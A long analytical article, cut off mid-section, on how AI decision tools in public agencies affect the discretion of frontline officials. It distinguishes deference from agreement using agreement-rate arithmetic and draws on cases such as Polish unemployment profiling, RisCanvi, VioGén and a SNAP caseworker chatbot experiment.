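# AI assistants in public institutions: performance targets, workflow and professional discretion

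## Professional discretion in public services and the AI tools that enter it

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases. They grant or refuse benefits, rate disability claims, rule on asylum applications and decide whether a child needs protection. Frontline officials, such as caseworkers, claims raters and social workers, make or prepare these decisions. Legislation seldom settles a case completely, so officials usually have some discretion, meaning a range of decisions they may lawfully choose among.

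Agencies now give many of these officials AI tools, meaning software that summarises, searches, drafts, scores or recommends. Scholars disagree about whether such tools narrow or widen the scope for professional judgment. Performance targets and workflow may also affect it. Many officials have targets for how many cases they close, and an agency can build a tool into the required steps of the work or let staff choose when to use it.

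### Why frontline officials have discretion

Public employees often have to apply general rules to particular cases in limited time. The standard account of how they do this is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions.

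Lipsky gave several reasons why front-line workers' discretion survives attempts to remove it. Some situations are too complicated to cover with written instructions. Others call for a response to the individual, because the public wants agencies to make allowance for special circumstances as well as to be impartial. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to think that workers can help them. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. The welfare regulations of Lipsky's day were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so staff could follow the basic eligibility conditions faithfully but had to be selective about the rest.

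Most of Lipsky's book is about workload. A legal services lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and be actively working on a dozen of their cases. An observer in one criminal court found that it disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Officials in this position ration their effort. They develop routines, sort people quickly into familiar categories, and leave some files untouched. They also lower their idea of what the job requires, which makes it easier to accept results that fall short of the ideal. Lipsky's best-known claim is that these shortcuts together become the policy that citizens actually receive, and that policy is in an important sense made in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

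None of that depends on AI, but it affects what AI should be compared with. As Chang and Brewer (2022) note in their literature review, Lipsky traced discretion to coping with administrative dilemmas more than to officials' own values and preferences. An official without an AI tool may therefore already be deciding by rule of thumb rather than weighing each file with care.

Extra capacity does not reliably lead to extra care either. Lipsky argued that demand for a free public service grows to meet the supply, and compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where new lanes attracted drivers until the traffic jams returned. When an agency hires more caseworkers, each one's formal caseload falls, but the number of cases each actively works on stays about the same, and so does the time per client. If he was right, software that saves an official an hour a day will not by itself give her more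 time for each claim, since the agency can use the hour to take in more claims. Lipsky based this theory largely on American services of the 1960s and 1970s, and he said it applies less well where the pressures are weaker, as in a law office that limits its staff to four or five cases at a time.

The quality of a discretionary decision is hard to observe, so managers who want to control such work tend to count what they can. Lipsky's examples include monthly arrests for police officers and case-closing rates for social workers, neither of which shows whether a given decision was appropriate or fair. Counting still changes behaviour. Lipsky cites the sociologist Peter Blau, who studied an employment agency that began to judge its counsellors by how many clients they placed in jobs. The counsellors turned their attention to the clients who were easiest to place.

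A case-closing rate is a simple throughput target that requires a set number of cases or work points per period. Agencies may also set an accuracy target, which requires a stated quality review to find a certain share of decisions correct. An accuracy target may not fix the problems of crude counting, because it measures agreement with whatever standard the reviewers apply, and staff can be expected to drift towards that standard as they would towards any other.

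### Legal and practical discretion in one benefits claim

Suppose a man who has lost his job claims income support. The regulations allow the agency to close his claim if he misses an interview without good cause, but they do not list what counts as good cause. He misses the interview and writes that he was looking after his mother, who had fallen ill. The official who opens the letter may accept the explanation, ask for evidence, offer another date, or close the claim. All four options are lawful, and her legal discretion is the freedom to choose among them.

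In practice, she has only the discretion that her workload, supervision and software allow. Suppose she has to finish twenty claims that day, and telephoning the man would take fifteen minutes while closing the claim would take two. She needs a supervisor's signature to accept an excuse without documents, but not to refuse one. The menu of accepted reasons on the screen where she records her decision includes the claimant's own illness but not a relative's. These conditions make refusal by far the easiest course, even though the regulations have not changed, and a colleague who read the same letter with more sympathy would probably refuse too.

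This is compression of discretion, in which decisions can in practice vary less with an official's own reading of the case, although the legal range is unchanged. In the example, the software's menu is one of three pressures, along with the daily quota and the signature rule. Repairing only the menu would remove only part of the problem, and a study that looked only at the menu would attribute all of it to the software.

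Scholars were debating such pressures well before AI assistants arrived. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK* (2006) examined whether Lipsky's theory still applied to professionals after some 25 years of reform and tighter managerial control. It distinguished discretion over rules, tasks and values, because reform might reduce one kind but not another. According to *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, some commentators held that managers had already ended frontline discretion through procedures, budgets and surveillance, a conclusion at odds with Lipsky's own analysis. Even if their claim is only partly true, it complicates any judgment about AI, because a tool may arrive in an office where discretion has been shrinking for decades.

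### From the street level to the system level

The best-known account of how computers affect discretion is the Dutch paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which describes three forms a large agency can take. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases themselves and computers at most store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through fixed electronic forms and decision trees, and the software leads the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design and manage the systems, answer the public's questions, or deal with objections.

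Their main case is the Dutch student grant. Officials once had enormous leeway over it. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and occasionally gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Form processors replaced the grant officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

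In the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button. This was not due to the computer alone, because the growing number of applicants also pushed the agency towards standard methods. The 1986 law then reduced the officers' legal discretion as well. Volume, legislation and software reinforced one another, and the case does not show how much each contributed. Before officers lost this discretion, they had sometimes used it badly.

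Bovens and Zouridis thought that much of the discretion had moved to the system designers rather than vanished, because the designers had to choose definitions and give vague legal terms a fixed meaning. The designers of the student-finance system wrote one interpretation of the travel-expense rules into its algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects everyone's cases, not just those handled by one grant officer.

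The two authors limited their claim to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Laws with an if/then structure translate easily into code, unlike laws that name interests for an official to weigh. Newer software has weakened this limit on automation. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report for the French government, Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) point out that older rules-based automation copes poorly with free-form text and complicated letters. Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to an instruction, can work with such material. A decision tree of the 1990s could not have handled the letter about the sick mother, but a language model can summarise it, compare it with the guidance and draft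 a reply.

### Two rival expectations

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed the then-small literature on digital technology and frontline work and named its two positions. The curtailment thesis holds that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion, while the enablement thesis holds that it gives frontline workers resources they can use for their own purposes. Later researchers who build on the review expect the effect to depend on context and on how an agency uses the technology.

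Stephen Goldsmith, a professor of urban policy, argues in an interview published by Harvard Kennedy School that AI can support professional discretion. He and Juncheng Yang propose "accountable discretion", in which city workers get more room to use their judgment and software keeps a record that others can review. A health inspector with a restaurant's full history on her screen could tell an honest first mistake from a pattern of unsafe behaviour. Goldsmith presents this as a design for city government, not a measured result. He also expects supervisors to use AI to find, for instance, an inspector who issues warnings where colleagues issue fines. This may expose bias, but it may equally teach inspectors that it is safest to do what everyone else does, which would discourage the judgment the record was meant to support.

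A Canadian study shows why the two theses can both be partly true of one tool. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They tested whether language software could use caseworkers' notes to track a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan. The software could flag progress and gaps, which might help a busy worker. It failed on cases that depended on judgment grounded in social work training, which were the cases where practitioners would have wanted help. The study analysed existing notes and did not observe caseworkers using the tool in live cases. Its language model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, so a current model might do better on the difficult cases.

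### What each kind of tool hands to the official

The term "AI tool" covers products used at quite different points in a decision, and the case of the man who missed his interview can help distinguish them.

A score is a number or a risk band, such as the estimated likelihood that a claim is fraudulent or that a child will come to harm. It may determine how suspicious the official is before she reads the letter. She still has to decide how much weight to give the score, and officials do not always accept it. Moon and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which child welfare workers recognised faulty outputs and either overrode them or changed the inputs until the result looked right.

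A rules-based calculation applies fixed rules to the facts someone enters, for example to work out a weekly payment from income and rent, so the same facts always give the same answer. Such calculators predate the current wave of AI. Professionals who use them exercise discretion mainly in choosing what to enter.

A summary gives the official a shortened file. If it leaves out the mother's illness, the official still has the legal power to accept the illness as an excuse but never learns of it. Omissions from a summary can therefore determine the outcome of a case, even though summaries seem more modest than scores and recommendations because they do not tell anyone what to decide.

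A policy answer responds to a question such as whether caring for a relative can count as good cause. Using AI for these answers can save time. Cunéo and colleagues report that staff of one French public service cut their average response time from 19 days to three with an AI-powered document search. They also warn that generative systems can produce plausible but inaccurate information. An official who asks because she does not know the rule will find such errors hard to notice.

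An AI draft gives an official the wording of a letter or of the reasons for a decision. Singapore's civil servants have a secure tool called Pair for drafting, translating and summarising. An official who gets a draft before she has made up her mind starts from reasons that are not her own and edits them.

Finally, a tool can propose a decision ("close the claim: no good cause shown") for her to confirm or reject. The Dutch grant officers were in this position in the early 1980s. Estonia and South Korea are now developing AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, to perform administrative tasks under human supervision.

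Governments are adopting these tools quickly, though the available counts are rough. American federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most were still in preparation or on trial, and part of the rise reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 but said that its actual use had not changed much. More than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed at least one well-known chatbot. In France, Cunéo and colleagues cite a survey in which 49 percent of local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants had started at least one AI project. Another survey, by an organisation of senior local government managers, found that 40 percent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission, and inventories of approved systems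 will not include this use.

A count of systems does not show what an official does when the output is wrong. An official overrides a tool when she departs from what it recommends or calculates. If she accepts its output without enough checking, she may be showing automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice even when it is mistaken. Overrides are easier to observe because software can log them, but a low number could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking. A log alone is not enough to separate deference from honest agreement. Some tools, such as those that write summaries, would leave the log empty even when they omit the decisive fact, because they give the official no score or proposed decision to override.

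## How to tell deference from agreement

An agency that logs its decisions can calculate its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. A high rate, like a low count of overrides, proves little by itself. An official's decision may match the recommendation because she checked the recommendation and it was right, because she reached the same view herself, or because she accepted it without checking.

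### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose a tool recommends yes or no in 1,000 benefit claims and is right in 900 of them. Office A's officials override it 50 times, always when it is wrong. They correct half of its 100 errors, so 950 of their decisions are correct. Office B's officials also override it 50 times, but in 45 of those cases the tool was right. They correct five errors and add 45 of their own, which leaves 860 correct decisions. Office C's officials never override the tool and get 900 right, so Office B would make more correct decisions if it did the same.

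Offices A and B both have an agreement rate of 95 percent. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Correct advice accepted | 900 of 900 (100%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
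| Final decisions correct | 95% | 86% | 90% |

Officials in Office B accept good and bad advice equally often. They reject some of the tool's recommendations, but they show no skill at spotting its mistakes. A clerk who reversed the recommendation in 50 randomly chosen files could expect the same result.

The general relation is short. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *a* the share of correct advice that officials accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

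agreement rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*w*

share of decisions correct = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how often officials agree with the tool when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. If the tool is right in 90 percent of cases and officials agree with it in 95 percent, their own decisions could be right in anywhere from 85 to 95 percent. An agency can estimate both rates by having reviewers establish the right answer in a random sample of files.

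That sample has to include files in which nobody overrode the tool. A reviewer who opened only Office A's overrides would find all 50 justified and miss the 50 wrong decisions that went through. Audits of overrides, such as the one at the US veterans' agency, can find cases where staff were wrong to reject a tool's advice, but they can find cases where staff were wrong to accept it only if they also include files without overrides. Experimenters can measure acceptance of wrong advice more easily because they can deliberately insert wrong advice into the test cases.

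If the tool's accuracy is known, an agreement rate higher than that accuracy shows that officials accepted some of the tool's errors. For example, if officials agree with the tool in 95 percent of cases and it is right in only 90 percent, they must have accepted its errors in at least 5 percent of all cases.

Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell whether staff agree with an AI tool or merely defer to it. In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 federal AI systems, with entries on each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines every entry and concludes that the register obscures the human discretion and training needed to run the systems. Readers can learn that a tool exists, but not how often staff depart from it or whether they are right to.

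### The decision the official would have made alone

Even the full table is not enough to identify deference. An official defers when she follows the tool's recommendation just because the tool gave it, and either would have reached a different decision from her own reading of the case or never formed a reading of her own. Identifying deference therefore requires knowing what she would have decided without the tool.

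Officials in Office C accept all of the tool's answers. They may read each file and would have reached the same answer without the tool in all 1,000 cases, mistakes included, in which case the tool has changed nothing. Or they may be officials who would have been right in 850 cases on their own: 790 of the 900 that the tool gets right, and 60 of the 100 that it gets wrong. In that case they disagreed with the tool 170 times and deferred to it each time, which prevented 110 errors and introduced 60 new ones.

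Office C's log looks the same in both versions. In the second, deference raised accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, so it is not always a fault. Even with that improvement, 60 people received a wrong decision that an official working alone would have got right.

Researchers can learn what people would have decided without the advice by asking them before showing it. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) did this in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, with a version of RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons. Participants read a list of facts about a released prisoner and estimated the chance that he would be back in prison within two years. They then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants were online workers, while others were students or practitioners of data science, criminology or social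 work, including professionals who use RisCanvi in their jobs.

Participants tended to move their estimates towards the tool's prediction, and their overall accuracy improved slightly. The researchers measured accuracy by how reliably a person who returned to prison received a higher estimate than one who did not. They did not count correct answers because most released prisoners do not reoffend, so predicting "no" every time would score well. The experiment shows that the tool caused some of the later agreement, but it used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, and nobody's release depended on the answers.

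Asking officials for their own view before they see the recommendation makes them form one, when on a busy day they might have gone straight to the recommendation. An agency could instead withhold the advice in a random share of cases and compare the results. This would measure the tool's average effect but would not identify which decisions were deferential. Comparing decisions from before and after the tool was introduced is the easiest method but the least reliable, because agencies often change other things at the same time, as the Dutch student-grant agency did.

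### Three tests for compression of discretion

Unlike deference, which concerns single decisions, compression of discretion is a pattern across many decisions, and an agency can test for it without determining the right answer in every case.

One test is whether officials differ less on similar cases after they start using the tool. A researcher can give the same files to 20 officials, or compare the grant rates of officials who receive their cases at random. Suppose individual grant rates ranged from 40 to 70 percent before the tool and from 54 to 58 percent afterwards. A claimant's result would then depend much less on which official decides the case.

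A narrower spread of decisions may mean fewer errors. If several officials had misunderstood what counts as good cause for missing an interview and the tool corrected them, claimants have lost nothing of value. Unfair decisions also cause variation, as when Dutch officers gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. A wide spread can mislead too, since it may persist only because half the office follows the tool blindly and the other half ignores it.

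Another test is whether officials respond less to facts missing from the tool's data. The researcher prepares pairs of files that differ in only one such fact, such as whether a man who missed his interview was caring for his sick mother. If that fact changed the outcome in 40 of 100 pairs before the tool was introduced and changes it in only 10 now, officials have largely stopped considering it. This is closer to what people fear from automation than a general narrowing is.

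The test depends on choosing a fact that ought to matter. An official who stops noticing an irrelevant fact, such as that a student arrived by car, may make better decisions as a result. The researcher also has to compare final outcomes rather than overrides, because officials can account for a fact outside the assistant's inputs by adjusting what they enter. The recommendation then changes, the official accepts it, and the log records agreement even though the official's own judgment decided the case.

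The remaining test is whether it is now harder or riskier for the official to depart from the tool than to follow it. Departing may require ten minutes of typing or a supervisor's signature, or the official may fear blame if the case goes wrong. An investigator can count the minutes and signatures and ask staff about the fear. Heavy burdens do not prove compression, because officials who agree with the tool never face them. Some burdens are also worth having, such as a written reason for an override, which protects the claimant when the official has a bad motive.

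*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how such burdens affect behaviour. In the model, a caseworker has a limited number of overrides to use across a series of cases, and she should override only when the gain in the present case exceeds the value of keeping that override for later. The smallest version has two cases and one override. Suppose there is an even chance that she will agree with the default in the second case and gain nothing by overriding it, and that if she disagrees, an override would gain 10 points of welfare on average. Keeping the override is then worth five points. If using it in the first case would gain only four, she should let the default stand even though she is sure that it is wrong.

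Disagreement of this sort does not appear in an override log. The number of overrides will also change as overriding becomes more or less burdensome, even if her opinion of the default stays the same. The same researchers looked for such a pattern in records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no AI recommendations, so the researchers inferred a default rule from the placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

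For each additional household that left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter against the rule were about 5 percent lower. The odds of any override were about 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that households that wait over a weekend may be more unusual cases. The results fit the idea of an override budget without proving it, but they are a good reason not to treat an override rate as a fixed measure of an office's independence.

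### Poland: few overrides, many adjusted answers

Poland's employment offices began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software sorted each person into one of three groups based on the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor chose the others from set lists during an interview. About a third of the unemployed were in the third group, which excluded them from the regular support programmes. Counsellors could change the result if they typed in a justification.

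Counsellors seldom changed the profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites an early ministry count in which they had changed only 0.58 percent of them. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one. About half therefore knew how to change a profile and had at some point thought it worth doing, so ignorance of the option cannot explain why they did it so rarely.

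The rate does not show that the profiles were right. Unlike in the example of the three offices, there was no independent record of which profile each person belonged in, so nobody could divide the advice into correct and incorrect. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found, in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, that the designers of the scoring had relied on unreliable data and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. In a government evaluation cited in *Poland*, AlgorithmWatch's article on the end of the system, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Staff accepted more than 99 percent of the tool's results even though many of their offices called it useless, so they probably did not all agree with it on the merits.

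Departing from the tool clearly meant extra work and personal risk for counsellors. The software displayed a warning that every change was recorded, and the ministry could inspect the justifications. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, which left little time to write a justification.

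One question in the tool asked what made it hard for the person to take up work and offered 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Some counsellors ticked whatever seemed nearest. For a homeless person, one chose "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills if it was hygiene. Others asked about further problems until they found one on the list. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

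Counsellors were therefore still using judgment, much of it when they entered the answers. Unemployed people could not see the answer list or correct what the counsellor ticked, and they had no right to appeal the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. The override rate thus understates how much discretion remained. But hidden adjustments are harder to review than open overrides, and they can hurt claimants as easily as help them.

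Nobody appears to have compared counsellors' decisions on identical files, so the evidence on variation is indirect. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was in effect the final decision in many areas, while elsewhere staff treated it as part of a wider assessment. A single national rate hides that difference. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, objecting that the government, not parliament, had decided which personal data the tool could use. The government abolished the system the following year. The ruling did not settle whether the counsellors had exercised real oversight.

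### RisCanvi and VioGén: two figures of 95 percent

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2010 to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Psychologists, social workers and other staff assess the inmate every six months and enter the results, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 staff called validators then confirm or change that rating. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, says the validators' rating matches the program's in at least 95 percent of cases.

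This is an official's estimate from an interview, with no published count to support it. It also describes the risk level, not the decision to release someone, which other considerations may affect. Validators may agree partly because their colleagues have already used judgment in scoring the inmate. A psychologist who thinks a man is dangerous can score him accordingly, and the validator may then have nothing to change.

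Whether the validators should have changed more ratings depends on how accurate the tool is. An official report of 2014 found that the tool had rated 77 percent of those who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not reoffend as low. An outside researcher showed from the same data that 82 percent of the people rated medium or high had not reoffended. These figures are consistent if about 11 percent of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, the tool would then have rated 85 of the 110 who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 507 of the 890 who did not as low. That makes 592 ratings that matched what the inmates later did and 408 that did not. Validators who changed only 50 ratings would have left at least 358 of those 408 unchanged.

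It would be unfair to call all 358 mistakes, because a medium rating expresses a probability, and a man may deserve one and still stay out of trouble. The yes-or-no method can therefore show that many ratings did not match later events, but not that a validator should have known better in a given case. Officials have also adjusted the tool's cut-off points since 2014. Castillo Ocaranza, who co-authored the RisCanvi experiment, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter without the tool, some of the 95 percent probably reflects its influence on them, and that influence may have favoured inmates.

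RisCanvi's auditors have since reached different conclusions. The Catalan justice department says an outside audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictive power robust and comparable to similar instruments abroad. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) examined all five risks the tool estimates and proposed changes to the algorithm and its transparency. But the auditing company Eticas found "substantial deficiencies" in RisCanvi's reliability, as Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews.

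*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (Ara, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the department was planning to recalibrate the tool that year. The study it describes found that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. An agreement rate leaves these prisoners out because they had no current rating for anyone to accept or change.

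Spanish police have used VioGén nationally since 2007 to estimate the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act* puts the number of cases at six million or more. Officers may override the tool's score, and the usually cited figure is that they accept it 95 percent of the time. If that rate held across all six million cases, officers would have used their power to override the score about 300,000 times.

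The match with RisCanvi's figure means little, since the tools predict different events and different kinds of staff check them. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study that covers both tools, concludes that the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act is ineffective in practice. A 95 percent acceptance rate could not establish this without evidence of how often the scores were wrong and what the officers would have decided unaided, though the conclusion may be true.

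The deaths are more troubling than the acceptance rate. Of the women whose cases police had entered in the system, 274 were later killed, and dozens of them had a rating of low or no risk. To judge whether officers deferred to those scores, an investigator would have to reopen the files and check for warnings the tool had missed. The investigator would also need the files of women with similar warnings and low scores who came to no harm, because raising the score in every such case might leave too little protection for the women in greatest danger.

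## What experiments show officials do with AI advice

Anyone reviewing the VioGén files would have to guess what each officer would have decided without the score. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing at random who sees the advice and deciding which advice will be wrong.

Few experiments on AI advice have involved people who handle public cases for a living, and the results differ. Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles often gave up correct answers when a chatbot suggested wrong ones. Child protection workers in an American county protected children better with a risk score, although they did not simply follow it. Dutch police officers trusted a tool more when it confirmed what they already thought.

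### A chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers on the rules of SNAP, the American food assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average and worked for nonprofit organisations that help people apply for benefits. They advise clients and do not decide claims, so they are not strictly frontline officials. They also cover a dozen or more programmes, while government eligibility staff specialise in a few.

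The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-4 to write scenarios based on federal records of mistakes that government staff had made in real SNAP cases. Specialists who had audited SNAP cases then revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. A card beside each question gave the client's age, gender, employment, citizenship and disability status. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for a client over 60 who receives a disability or retirement benefit but not for a younger adult with no legal disability.

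Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions without looking anything up. Thirty-one saw only the question and the card. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if being typed. The researchers had collected the suggestions in advance from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, picking the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels, from 53 percent (24 of 45 suggestions correct) to 100 percent. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but the results do not depend on how often a particular model is right.

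Experienced caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. The questions were meant to be hard, and random guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. The least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised the average by 8 percentage points. Chatbots that were right 80 to 93 percent of the time raised it by 24 points, and the best, at 96 to 100 percent, raised it by 27.

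Caseworkers with the best chatbots answered 76 percent of questions correctly, although copying every suggestion would have given them a nearly perfect score. This shortfall was largest on hard questions. Caseworkers answered 22 percent of those correctly without help and 65 percent when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call the shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust causes it.

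### What a wrong suggestion did

These averages mix the effects of good and bad suggestions. To separate them, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers with no chatbot answered 38.0 percent of these correctly. Accuracy fell to 18.5 percent with a wrong suggestion and rose to 72.9 percent with a correct one.

The first three columns of percentages in the table below are results from Gosciak and colleagues. The last column, calculated from them, shows how accurate a chatbot would need to be on such questions for caseworkers to do no worse with it than without it.

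| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 17% |

If *C* is caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, *W* their accuracy with a wrong one and *R* their accuracy with a correct one, then a chatbot improves their accuracy only if it is right more than (*C* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*) of the time. For easy questions, which staff usually get right, this threshold is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or 0.81. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time would therefore make staff less accurate on easy questions, while one that is right only 25% of the time would still help them on hard ones. An agency that knows only a chatbot's overall accuracy cannot tell whether staff should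 consult it on routine matters.

The figures for easy questions should be read with some caution, partly because there were only four such questions. The models seldom produced usable wrong answers to easy questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the caseworkers without a chatbot had answered them, then used the same caseworkers as the comparison group. Some questions will have counted as easy partly because that group happened to do well on them, which exaggerates the fall. The break-even figures assume that a suggestion has the same effect whether the chatbot is good or bad overall. The results support this assumption, since how often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality.

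Even with these reservations, the experiment provides unusually direct evidence of deference. On the easy questions, 75 percent of caseworkers answered correctly on their own, but only about 30 percent did so after a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. The chatbot therefore led about six in ten of those who would have been right to a wrong answer. More than a third of the participants failed a check of whether they were reading closely, but carelessness does not explain the result, because accuracy on the easy questions fell even further among those who passed, from 78.7 to 23.9 percent.

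Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as the one about medical travel. Caseworkers without suggestions got 33.1 percent of these questions right, and caseworkers with wrong suggestions got 6.9 percent. Four questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but these are the cases where a client most needs someone to notice the facts on the card.

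Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy and its real accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones, which looks more like habit than a judgment about each answer. The suggestions hardly saved any time, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

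Gosciak and colleagues regard unused correct suggestions as a bigger problem than wrong ones that people follow, and the numbers support this. If the rates for all 35 questions held for a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time, caseworkers answering 100 questions would get about 23 wrong despite a correct suggestion. Wrong suggestions would lead them to miss about three more that they would have answered correctly on their own. If they followed every suggestion, the 23 errors would disappear, but the three would become about six. Most clients would gain from the change, but a few would get wrong advice that a caseworker on her own would not have given them. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does, since a family that wrongly believes it is ineligible may never apply.

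The test conditions probably made wrong suggestions more harmful than they would be at work. Participants could not check anything, whereas 45 percent said they normally used Google more than once a day to answer clients' questions. The suggestions also came without references. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the study, quotes the official policy in its answers, so a doubtful caseworker can look at the rule. (Nava employs one of the researchers.) In other respects the test was easier than real work. Participants did not have to work out what to ask, and the accuracy of Nava's chatbot fell from 85 to 76 percent when the multiple-choice options were removed.

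### A pilot in which use declined

The chatbot in the experiment put a suggestion beside every question, whether or not the caseworker wanted one. In an office, staff may have to open the tool and type a question. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. During the pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time unless their organisations kept encouraging them.

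Caseworkers may have used the chatbot less because they had learned the answers to their most common questions, found it quicker to ask a colleague, or noticed mistakes, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the tool was bad. These explanations have different implications for the agency, and the falling number of queries is consistent with all of them. The decline does show that neither the gains nor the losses from the experiment will carry over in full to an office where people can ignore the tool, because caseworkers who stop opening the chatbot neither get its help nor defer to it.

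Digital Government Hub also reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This is best read as a relative improvement, because the average gain across all chatbots in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues was 21 percentage points on a base of 49 percent, or about 44 percent. A manager who read the figure as 40 percentage points would expect nearly twice the actual gain.

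### A risk score in child protection

The most important field experiment took place in a child protection agency, where a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or put an innocent family through an investigation. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a county where teams of social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports of possible abuse or neglect. Each team has about five members and only minutes for each family. One member usually looks up records while another takes notes, and the team then decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30 percent of reports.

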